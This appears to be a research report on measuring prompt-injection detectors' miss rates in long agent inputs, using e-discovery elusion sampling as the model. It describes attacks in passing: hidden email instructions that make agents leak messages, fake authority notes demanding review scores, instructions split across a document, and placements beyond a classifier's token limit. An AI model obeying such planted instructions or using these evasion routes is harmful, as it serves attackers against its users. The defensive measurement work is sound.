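# Estimating how many hidden malicious instructions a detector misses in very long agent inputs

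## Injection detectors, long agent inputs and the meaning of recall

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material an AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of its user. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email search, a web browser or a payment service. Companies that run agents often screen this material with a detector, a program that marks whether a piece of text contains an injection. Every detector misses some injections, and a missed injection looks the same as a harmless item in the detector's results. Misses therefore have to be estimated, which is hard when an agent reads hundreds of thousands of words and almost none of them are hostile. Lawyers who search millions of documents for a court case have worked on a similar problem for decades.

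### How an injection reaches an agent

An agent begins with a request from its user. It calls a tool, the surrounding software adds the tool's output to the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model then chooses its next step. After a few dozen steps, the context may hold emails, calendar entries, web pages, source code and bank records, and strangers may have written much of it. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, points out that position alone does not distinguish instructions from data.

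Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Commercial products have already failed in this way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without a click from the user, and a message in a public GitHub issue that led an agent to publish data from private code repositories.

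A detector usually sits between the tools and the agent and scores each tool output before it enters the context. Systems handle flagged outputs differently. In Liu's setting, the software drops the output, or stops the task and asks a human. Kale and Vishwanath describe a detector that uses little compute and passes suspicious items to a slower second check. Anthropic's coding tool still gives the agent the flagged text, with a warning attached, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

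### Kinds of detector

The most common detector is a small classifier, a language model of roughly 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator (0.5 is the usual default). Small classifiers are fast, but they take in little text at once. The fifteen that Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Where a classifier's documentation said to split longer text into segments, as it did for a few, Liu used the highest segment score. For the rest, Liu cut the text off at the limit. Small classifiers also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. One of them, PIGuard, had 1,116 training examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code answers. It caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but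 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tools. In both tests Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge instead. Liu gave two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The judges caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks, again with 1% of harmless items flagged, while the best small classifier caught 82% and 100%. The judges did worse despite seeing the user's request, which most small classifiers never receive. Judges are also slow, taking around a second per item according to Kale and Vishwanath. The wording of the question probably matters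 a good deal. Liu's question was about actions, and one judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA injections that tried to change the answer to the user's own task. Liu did not try other wordings.

Other detectors use the protected model's internal signals. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Dong, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained such probes on the hidden states just before an agent begins its reply. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

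High probe scores need careful interpretation. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven simple facts about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output, separated attacks from harmless moments almost as well as the probes did. At the default threshold, the standard probes still flagged a median 80% of cases when the injection was removed from the same moment of the same task. Adding such cases and harmless text in the attack's formatting to the training data, and using a somewhat different classifier, reduced this to 17%. The choice of signal also affects which attacks a detector misses. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that signals from the model's attention separated successful attacks from harmless text more strongly, while probes for the presence of an injection often did better on failed attacks.

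### Six measures from four counts

Whatever its design, a detector sorts items into two piles, and each pile holds some injected and some harmless items. Suppose an agent's tools return 100,000 items, of which 1,000 contain an injection:

| | Injected | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these numbers.

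- Recall is the share of all injections that the detector flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is one minus recall: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 990 of 99,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that do contain an injection: 900 of 1,890, or about 48%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that contain an injection: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
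- Elusion is the share of the unflagged set that contains an injection: 100 of 98,110, or about 0.1%.

The miss rate is easy to confuse with elusion. Both have the 100 missed injections as the numerator, but the miss rate divides by all injections, while elusion divides by everything the detector let through. Here the miss rate is about a hundred times elusion, so a vendor could truthfully say that only one unflagged item in a thousand is hostile even though the detector misses one attack in ten.

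Precision and elusion also depend on prevalence. With prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate f, precision is pR / (pR + (1 − p)f), and elusion is p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − f)). Real-world prevalence can be far below 1%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) summarizes a web survey by Khodayari and colleagues that covered 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. At that prevalence, the detector in the table would still have a recall of 90%, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every injection present, and its elusion would be about one in a million. A detector that flagged nothing would have a recall of zero and an elusion of one in 100,000.

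### Recall needs a false positive rate beside it

High recall is easy to get if false alarms don't matter. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and one that flags 69% of items at random has a recall of about 69%.

That second figure is a useful baseline for an October 2026 comparison by Rai, which tested several detectors for retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches documents for a language model to answer from. Rai had one language model write the test records and a larger one check the labels, producing 311 malicious and 342 safe records. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier built to detect injections, had a recall of 0.900 and a false positive rate of 0.690. A classifier from the company ProtectAI had a recall of 0.888 and a false positive rate of 0.070. Prompt-Guard therefore caught about 280 attacks and wrongly flagged about 236 safe records, while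 ProtectAI's classifier caught about 276 attacks and wrongly flagged about 24 safe records. Ranking the two by recall alone would put the worse one first. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety filter, had a recall of 0.437 and a false positive rate of 0.459, so it flagged a slightly larger share of the safe records than of the malicious ones.

Rai attributes this to the classifiers receiving the retrieved text without the user's question, when ordinary documentation is full of commands. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article. The records were synthetic and nearly half were attacks, so the exact rates may not hold for live traffic, but the direction of the comparison is hard to dispute.

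Recall also depends on the threshold. At its default setting on AgentDojo, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections and flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs. When Liu raised the threshold on the same data until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, recall fell to the 2.1% given earlier. Prompt-Guard-86M's recall was 90.0% in Rai's test and 9.5% on AgentDojo at a false positive rate of 1%, but those tests differed in their data as well as their thresholds.

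A detector's false positive rate also depends on the harmless text used to test it. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which were typically short records containing no instructions. A false positive rate measured on ordinary prose may therefore poorly predict the rate an agent's operator will see.

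False alarms cost money even when they block nothing, because every flagged output goes to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath calculated this load for a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, in applications the probes had trained on. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send about 315,000 outputs to the second check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. Their retrained probe would send 74,000. Costs like these push operators to raise the threshold, which leads to more misses. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off for a classifier in its coding tool that judges the agent's planned actions rather than the text it reads. Adding a second stage cut the false positive rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions.

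### What counts as one item

An "item" in the table above could be a segment of a few hundred words, a whole tool output, everything the agent read for one task, or a session of many tasks. The same detector has a different recall and false positive rate for each.

False alarms add up when a single flag is enough to stop a task. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, but Liu calculates that it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because the average task had three or four outputs. Long inputs have many more parts. If an input of about 100,000 tokens is split into 200 segments and errors are independent, a detector that flags 1% of harmless segments will flag 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, of entirely harmless inputs.

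The same arithmetic inflates recall per input. Suppose the detector catches only half of the injected segments, and an input contains one of them. The input escapes only if the detector misses that segment and also raises no false alarm on the other 199, which happens about 7% of the time. Recall per input is then 93%, although recall per segment is 50%, and most of the difference comes from alarms on the wrong segment. Such an alarm may count as a catch if a person then stops the session and reads everything, but if the software removes only the flagged segment, the injection still reaches the agent. Scoring the long input in one piece avoids the build-up of false alarms but can reduce recall. *LongGuard* (2026) found that safety filters lost about 50 percentage points of recall on unsafe content, on average, as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words.

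Repeated attacks have the opposite effect. A detector that catches each injection with 90% probability will catch all five in a session only 59% of the time, again if the errors are independent. In a test reported in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With injection probes switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. These attack success rates depend on the model's own resistance as well as on the probes, so they do not measure recall. But an operator who cares whether an attacker ever succeeds would want the count by scenario.

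### The same problem in a lawsuit

In American civil litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, except privileged ones such as correspondence with lawyers. Lawyers call this discovery, or e-discovery when the records are electronic. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that the law requires a reasonable search proportionate to the amount in dispute, not a perfect one, though a court can penalize a party for withholding relevant documents. At first, teams of junior lawyers read everything. As collections grew, this became too expensive (one review needed 225 attorneys for 1.6 million documents), and firms began to filter by keyword. Many now use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software typically learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and then classifies or ranks the rest.

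Both methods leave behind a large set of documents that nobody reads, called the null set or discard pile. The other side cannot look through it, so the party that ran the search has to estimate what it missed. The searchers' own impression is a poor guide. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found about 20%. Their precision was 79%, and Grossman and Cormack observe that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall. They also warn against reporting the recall of one stage as the recall of the whole process. If keywords capture 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers then recognize 70% of those, the whole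 process finds 49%. The same multiplication applies to a fast injection probe followed by a slower check.

Injection detection fits this picture closely, with injections in place of relevant documents and the unflagged set in place of the discard pile. In both cases the misses are scattered through a mass of material that no one had planned to read. The first difference is who wrote the material. The employees whose emails turn up in a lawsuit were mostly doing their jobs, and even one who used code words to hide a fraud was not trying to evade the particular search that a law firm would run years later. An attacker can tailor an injection to evade a particular detector. Anyone can download many of the detectors in Liu's study, test different wordings on them and send only those that pass. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so he treats every detection rate in the study as an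 upper bound.

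## How input length changes what a detector catches

Researchers mostly test detectors on short text. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a defence against injections, reports that earlier work on prompt injection typically used contexts of 100 to 300 words. An agent may read a long email thread or a whole code repository. A detector can score an input of that size all at once, or it can split the input into segments, score each one, and flag the input if any segment scores above the threshold. Scoring everything at once tends to lose recall as the input grows. Scoring segments tends to raise more false alarms, and reducing them also lowers recall.

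### Reading the whole input at once

The most detailed measurements come from *LongGuard*, published in August 2026, which tested 15 guardrails. These are models that look for harmful content in general, such as toxic or dangerous requests. They are not injection detectors, so the results carry over only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because both kinds of model have to notice a short passage in a long text, but the exact percentages do not apply to injection detection.

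The researchers took short samples labeled safe or unsafe from 17 public safety benchmarks. They placed each sample at one of five positions in neutral Wikipedia text, making inputs of eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the Wikipedia text from causing alarms, they first removed every passage that any of a set of guardrails marked unsafe. The unsafe share of these inputs shrinks as they get longer. The researchers also built a second set of inputs by repeating an unsafe sample until it filled the whole length. This keeps the unsafe share at 100%, so any loss of recall on the second set must come from length itself.

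With neutral filler, mean recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. With the unsafe text repeated, it fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. If the effects of length and dilution by harmless text add up, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 percentage points lost with neutral filler, and dilution accounts for the other 33.

The average hides large differences between guardrails. These are the shares of unsafe inputs that four of them flagged:

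| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |

WildGuard looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on short inputs but is nearly useless at 4,096 words. Part of its trouble at the longest length was that 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format, which the researchers counted as errors. False alarm rates were little help in spotting these failures. Across the 15 guardrails, the share of safe inputs classified correctly fell by only 1.3 points on average. LlamaGuard3's false positive rate improved from 7.9% to 1.8% while it lost most of its recall.

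Guardrails also found unsafe text more easily at the start or end of an input than in the middle, and for user prompts this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. The general decline in recall does not seem to depend on using Wikipedia text as filler. The mean recall of six guardrails also fell by 41 points when the filler was chat conversations, 35 when it was source code and 33 when it was Chinese text.

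*LongGuard* also proposes an explanation for dilution. A language model computes its verdict at the last position of the input, using attention weights that determine how much each token contributes. These weights add up to one, so adding filler spreads the same total over more tokens. In the six guardrails the researchers examined, the attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs. The model's score for "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for "safe", and in many cases the verdict flipped. Attention, relative score and verdict were still correlated after the researchers controlled for length.

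The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, so they also intervened. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, they hid everything except the unsafe passage, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept an equal amount of filler instead, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input does not help unless the unsafe text survives. They then amplified the attention on the unsafe passage in the 5% of attention heads (the model's parallel attention units) that seemed to specialize in finding it. This raised recall by at most 6.4 points, and the same change to random heads did not help. Attention in those few heads is probably a fairly small part of the explanation.

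When a linear probe scores every token and takes the average, harmless tokens dilute the signal from an attack. If an attack has 50 tokens that each score 4, and harmless tokens score 0, the average is 2 in an input of 100 tokens but 0.02 in an input of 10,000. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Their probes looked for users seeking help with cyberattacks, so the finding applies to hidden instructions only by analogy. Training on long inputs would have raised the cost more than tenfold, so they instead replaced the average with the highest token score, or with the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This keeps harmless text from diluting the signal, but a longer input also gives harmless text more chances to produce a high maximum.

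### Injection detectors on long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injection detectors on documents for four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a resume, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. (This is a different group from the Liu who compared fifteen detectors on agent benchmarks.) For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 documents, each thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. The injected text was written to look as if it came from someone in authority. In a paper, for example, a fake message from the conference organizers told the reviewer to give a score of 8 or 9.

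They ran nine detectors on the documents with and without the injection. Most of the detectors flagged nearly everything or missed nearly everything. Three of the nine, on two of the tasks, show the range:

| Detector | Paper review: false positive rate | Paper review: miss rate | Email summary: false positive rate | Email summary: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
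| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 85% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same answer for every synthetic document in all four tasks, so their output carried no information. PIShield, which reads a language model's internal signals, did best, raising no false alarms and missing between 13% and 85% of injections depending on the task. With only 100 documents tested, its true false alarm rate could still be about 3%, which would matter to an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. Results on real papers, resumes, code changes and emails followed the same pattern.

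These results show that the detectors fail on long documents at the settings tested. They are weaker evidence that length is the cause, because the comparison did not include short versions of the same documents. A detector that flags everything may also just have its threshold in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues isolated length for some other defences by keeping the paper and the attack fixed and supplying the abstract, the abstract and two sections, or the full text. Against PromptLocate, a defence that tries to find and delete the injected passage, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with the abstract, 19% with two more sections and 45% with the full paper. These are attack success rates rather than miss rates, but the direction is the same as in *LongGuard*.

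### Scoring segments multiplies false alarms

Splitting the input is the obvious answer to dilution, because an injection of 50 words makes up a large share of a 200-word segment however long the whole input is. The cost is the build-up of false alarms described earlier. If a harmless input has m segments, the detector flags each with probability f and errors are independent, all m segments pass with probability (1 − f)^m. The false positive rate for the whole input is therefore

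F = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

An input of one million tokens, in segments of 512 tokens, has 1,954 segments. A detector that flags only 0.1% of harmless segments will then flag 1 − 0.999^1,954, or about 86%, of harmless inputs. To find out what the operator needs instead, solve for f:

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/m).

Holding F to 1% requires f to be about 0.0005%, or one false alarm in roughly 195,000 harmless segments.

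The formula assumes that errors on different segments are independent, which is usually wrong. Harmless segments from the same document resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few inputs, and the true F is then lower than the formula gives. Whatever the pattern of errors, F can never exceed m times f, so an operator who sets f to 1% divided by 1,954 keeps F at or below 1% without assuming independence. That value is almost identical to the one from the formula, but it may be much stricter than necessary. Measuring false alarms on whole inputs gives a direct estimate of F instead.

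*LongGuard* reports false positive rates for six guardrails on inputs cut into 64-word segments. The mean rate rose from 21.8% with 4 segments to 30.8% with 16 and 75.5% with 512. If the growth between 4 and 16 segments had continued as the formula predicts, the rate at 512 would have been above 99%. Part of the difference probably comes from clustering, and part from averaging over six guardrails with very different error rates. The researchers had already removed any filler that guardrails flagged as suspicious, so ordinary text would probably cause more false alarms.

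In the same experiment, the guardrails' mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the longest inputs rose from 40 to 78 with 256-word segments, but their false positive rate at that setting was 45%. The false positives barely lowered F1 because more than half of the benchmark's inputs were unsafe. In live traffic, where almost all inputs are harmless, nearly every alarm would be false at that rate.

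### Why a stricter threshold costs recall

Raising the threshold lowers f, but injected segments have to clear the same threshold. How much recall this costs depends on how far apart the scores of harmless and injected segments are. As an illustration, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the detector catches 90% of injected segments when it flags 1% of harmless ones. If the operator wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs at every length, the formula gives:

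| Input length in tokens | Segments | False positive rate allowed per segment | Recall per injected segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.05% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 196 | 0.005% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,954 | 0.0005% | 21% |

The detector and the injection are the same in every row. Only the amount of harmless text has changed.

Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and the loss can be smaller or larger than this. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured it for DeFuse, a small detector they built for injections that wait for a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores overlapping windows of 15 words, starting a new one every 5 words, and gives the document its highest window score. At each of seven lengths the researchers tested 500 harmless documents and 500 with an injection in the middle. Four of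 the lengths are enough to show the trend:

| Words | Windows | False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 22 | 30.6% | 99.2% |
| 500 | 102 | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 | 402 | 100.0% | 96.8% |

For the last column, they picked a new threshold at each length, just high enough that the detector flagged none of the 500 harmless documents. At 2,000 words, the injected documents still scored higher than nearly all the harmless ones, so the detector could still tell them apart, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 no longer separated them. Recall at that threshold stayed close to 100% at every length, even though the detector was flagging every document at 2,000 words. A report giving only recall would therefore have missed the effect of length.

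The loss of recall in the last column is small largely because the test injections came from the same generator as the training data. Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested DeFuse on 100-word documents with injections made from phrases it had not seen. DeFuse caught 88% of them at a false positive rate of 4.7%. With no false positives allowed, it caught 35% on average, though this varied widely between trials. A strict threshold keeps most of the recall only when the detector separates injected text from clean text almost perfectly.

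Sometimes no threshold gives the false positive rate an operator wants. In simulated agent sessions, DeFuse gave 4.5% of the harmless material practically the highest possible score, so no threshold produced a false positive rate near 1%. The researchers' procedure instead used a much stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attacks then succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% when the researchers allowed 5% false positives and 34.3% with no detector.

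A threshold that gives few false positives on one collection can give many on another. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold on emails from the company Enron, aiming for 5% false positives, and applied it to other collections at their natural lengths. The rate was 5.8% on other Enron emails, 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on government reports, which had a median of 6,690 words. They attribute the increase to the number of windows. This fits the government reports well, since extrapolating from the Enron emails with the formula gives 88%. But a collection of web pages had a false positive rate of 17.7% with about as many windows per document as the emails (40 against 38), so either the kind of text also matters or a minority of very long pages pushed the rate up.

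When all the documents were cut to 100 words, a threshold set the same way gave false positive rates between 3.6% and 8.5%, so length causes most of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also split each long document into segments and flagged the whole document if a detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced the miss rate of most detectors but sharply raised their false positive rate. No detector reached a good balance between the two rates at any segment size.

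### Instructions that no segment contains

Splitting an input into segments can make a detector miss an injection that falls across a boundary, because each half may look harmless. With non-overlapping segments of 512 tokens, a boundary will cut a randomly placed 50-token instruction about 10% of the time. Overlapping the segments fixes this for short instructions. If each window has W words and a new one starts every S words, any passage of up to W − S + 1 words will fit entirely within some window. For DeFuse, that limit is 11 words. But overlap also adds segments, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. Starting a new 512-token segment every 256 tokens roughly doubles the number of segments, so the false positive rate per segment must be about half as high to keep the overall rate the same.

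Overlap does not help when an attacker splits the instruction and puts the pieces far apart. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this payload splitting and gives the example of a resume with fragments of an instruction in different sections. A language model that reads the whole resume may combine the fragments and follow the instruction, even though no single fragment looks like an attack.

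*The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a two-layer defence for web-browsing agents. The first layer, a small scanner on the user's device, often failed to assemble instructions split across many elements of a web page. A larger model in the cloud, which read the joined text, recovered them in 95% of cases. But reading joined text suffers from dilution, so an operator may need both kinds of detector. Their false alarms then add up, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

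The length limits of small classifiers cause a simpler kind of miss. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens of a 100,000-token input reads about 0.5% of it. If injections are equally likely to appear anywhere, it can catch at most about 0.5% of them, apart from those in inputs it happens to flag because of harmless text. An attacker who knows the limit can reduce this to zero by placing the injection after the first 512 tokens. Changing the threshold won't help, because the classifier never reads the injection.

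A detector can also miss more attacks when it runs on longer text than it was trained on. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PIShield on text cut to 256 tokens, then ran it on text of up to 4,096 tokens. On a test set of short documents, it caught 99.2% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%. In the agent sessions, attacks still succeeded 29.2% of the time, barely less than with no detector. The researchers attribute this to the change in length. The original release of PIShield caught only 13.4% of injections in the short documents, but attacks in the agent sessions succeeded just 9.7% of the time against it.

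### The surrounding text matters too

A detector's score can depend on what kind of text makes an input longer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (June 2026) scored harmlessly worded instructions, such as those telling a model to translate its answer or write it in code, both alone and inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI's classifier gave them an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. These instructions become injections only when someone puts them in a document, so the score should have risen instead of falling.

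Biswas then tested whether length was responsible by surrounding the same instructions with either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding. Both versions were equally long, so added length cannot explain the difference. Somehow, surrounding an instruction with ordinary prose makes this classifier score the instruction as ordinary too.

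By contrast, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored the harmless-sounding instructions near zero in every setting, including 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document. For attacks like these, its recall on short inputs is already so low that longer inputs can hardly lower it further.

The longest document with an injection in this study had 206 tokens, well within the classifiers' limit of 512, so truncation does not explain the misses. Because the documents were so short, the study also does not show what happens at 100,000 tokens. It does warn that the choice of filler can affect tests on long inputs. A tester who pads short attacks with meaningless text could find that ProtectAI's classifier gets better with length, but would find that it gets worse with real documents. The choice of filler mattered much less in *LongGuard*, where filler on the same topic as the unsafe text raised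 recall by only 2 to 4 points over random filler.

Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model as a judge, with a threshold that flagged 1% of short harmless prompts. It missed 80.5% of the documents containing task-changing instructions. Yet the judge ranked a random injected document above a random harmless one about 91% of the time, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more injections while still flagging no more than 1% of harmless documents. ProtectAI's classifier missed 99.3% of the task-changing injections even when Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents.

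### Recall by length at a fixed false positive rate

A single recall figure for a detector is close to meaningless if its inputs vary much in length. A report has to give recall at each length, as a curve or a table, with the false positive rate for whole inputs held constant. Keeping the threshold fixed is not a substitute. With a fixed threshold, as inputs got longer, DeFuse's recall stayed near 100% but its false alarms rose sharply, while LlamaGuard3's false alarms fell but its recall dropped sharply. A report that gave only DeFuse's recall or only LlamaGuard3's false alarms would hide these failures.

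Fixing the false positive rate for whole inputs also limits how much alarms on the wrong segment can inflate recall. If harmless text triggers an alarm in only 1% of inputs, these alarms can add at most about one percentage point to recall.

A tester would sort harmless inputs into groups by length, set a threshold for each group that flags 1% of its inputs, and measure recall on injected inputs of the same length. The inputs used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to test it. Liu set thresholds on the same harmless outputs that he evaluated, and notes that this favours the detectors. Using the same attacks at every length also helps, because a change in recall then cannot come from a change in the attacks. *MINE* does this with 694 short inputs, each paired with an expanded version of about 4,000 words.

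Averaging the results over all lengths would hide much of the variation between them. The average depends on the mix of lengths in the test, and an attacker who controls a document can often make it longer. The highest miss rate at any length the agent accepts is usually more informative.

Verifying the false positive rate for long inputs takes a lot of harmless text. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmless inputs in a length group with no false alarms, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If each input is a million tokens long, someone has to make sure that about 300 million tokens of text are harmless.

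## Sampling the unflagged material: the elusion test

Unlike a tester who builds the test inputs, an operator watching live traffic does not know which ones contain an injection, and reading everything the detector let through would take far too long. Lawyers face the same problem with the discard pile, the documents set aside as irrelevant. They read a random sample of the pile, count the relevant documents and scale up to the whole pile. This is called an elusion test because it measures elusion, the share of the pile that is relevant.

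### The procedure

With injections in place of relevant documents, the test goes like this:

1. Fix the unflagged set. Stop changing the detector and its threshold, and list every item it let through over some period. Call the number of items U.
2. Draw a simple random sample of n items from the list, so that every item has the same chance of selection.
3. Have people read each sampled item and decide whether it contains an injection.
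4. Divide the number of injections they find by n. This is the estimated elusion, E.
5. Multiply E by U to estimate the number of misses. If the detector found F injections, then

recall = F / (F + E × U).

The list in step 1 has to include text that the detector never scored, such as the part of a document beyond a classifier's length limit. Otherwise, the estimate excludes any injections in that text. Step 3 also assumes that the readers make no mistakes, although they sometimes do.

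Lilith Bat-Leah of the e-discovery company Epiq gives a worked example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. A review leaves 100,000 documents unread. Lawyers read a random 383 of them and find 5 relevant ones, so elusion is about 1.3%. The 95% interval is 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents. Recall is therefore between 91% and 99% if the review had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found only 4,000.

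The result depends on F because elusion means little without prevalence to compare it with. When the detector flags only a small share of the traffic, the miss rate is roughly elusion divided by prevalence. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 2% are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones, so elusion is 0.67%. That is a third of the 2% prevalence, so the review missed about a third of the relevant documents. Their 95% interval for recall is already wide, from 41% to 83%, but it should be wider because it treats the 2% as exact when it came from an earlier sample.

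A random sample of the whole collection, flagged items included, needs no separate prevalence figure, but it will contain hardly any relevant items if they are rare. In the first part of her ACEDS article, Bat-Leah describes a random sample of 383 documents that contains 8 relevant ones, 6 of which the software had found. The recall estimate is 75%, with an interval from 35% to 97%.

### Where the 2,399 comes from

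Lawyers often draw about 2,400 documents for an elusion test. The number became known through *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex-discrimination suit in which magistrate judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving document review by machine learning. The parties agreed to estimate the share of relevant documents among about three million emails, with 95% confidence and a margin of plus or minus two percentage points. The textbook formula for this is

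n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, d is the margin (0.02) and p is the share being estimated. Nobody knows p in advance, so the convention is to use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. The result is 2,401, and a small correction for the size of the collection brings it down to 2,399. The correction is tiny for any large collection, so a sample for 30 million emails would be almost the same size.

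The defendant then proposed a second random sample of 2,399 documents, drawn from those the trained software had discarded, to check that none were highly relevant, and Peck accepted this. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Rule 72(a) Objection* (2012) that 2,399 documents were enough to estimate the share of relevant documents but far too few to estimate recall, and they asked for 16,555.

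They were right about the arithmetic. The defendant expected 1.5% of about 2.5 million documents to be relevant. If the software had found none of them, elusion would have been about 1.5%, which is within two points of zero. A two-point margin is therefore too wide to distinguish a search that found every relevant document from one that found none.

The actual margin of error is less than two percentage points when relevant documents are a small share of the discards, but it is still wide for estimating recall. Suppose the software had found 70% of the 37,500 relevant documents. A sample of 2,399 discards would contain about 11 of the missed documents, and the 95% interval for recall would run from about 57% to 82%. With 16,555 discards, it would run from about 65% to 75%.

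The smaller number is still common. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case in Illinois, a court-appointed special master wrote that an elusion sample typically contains between 1,000 and 2,400 documents, with 95% confidence and a 2% margin. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 contained two relevant documents. That suggests the search missed about 490 relevant documents, but anything from 60 to 1,800 would be consistent with the sample. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search had found.

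### Mistakes in a second stage

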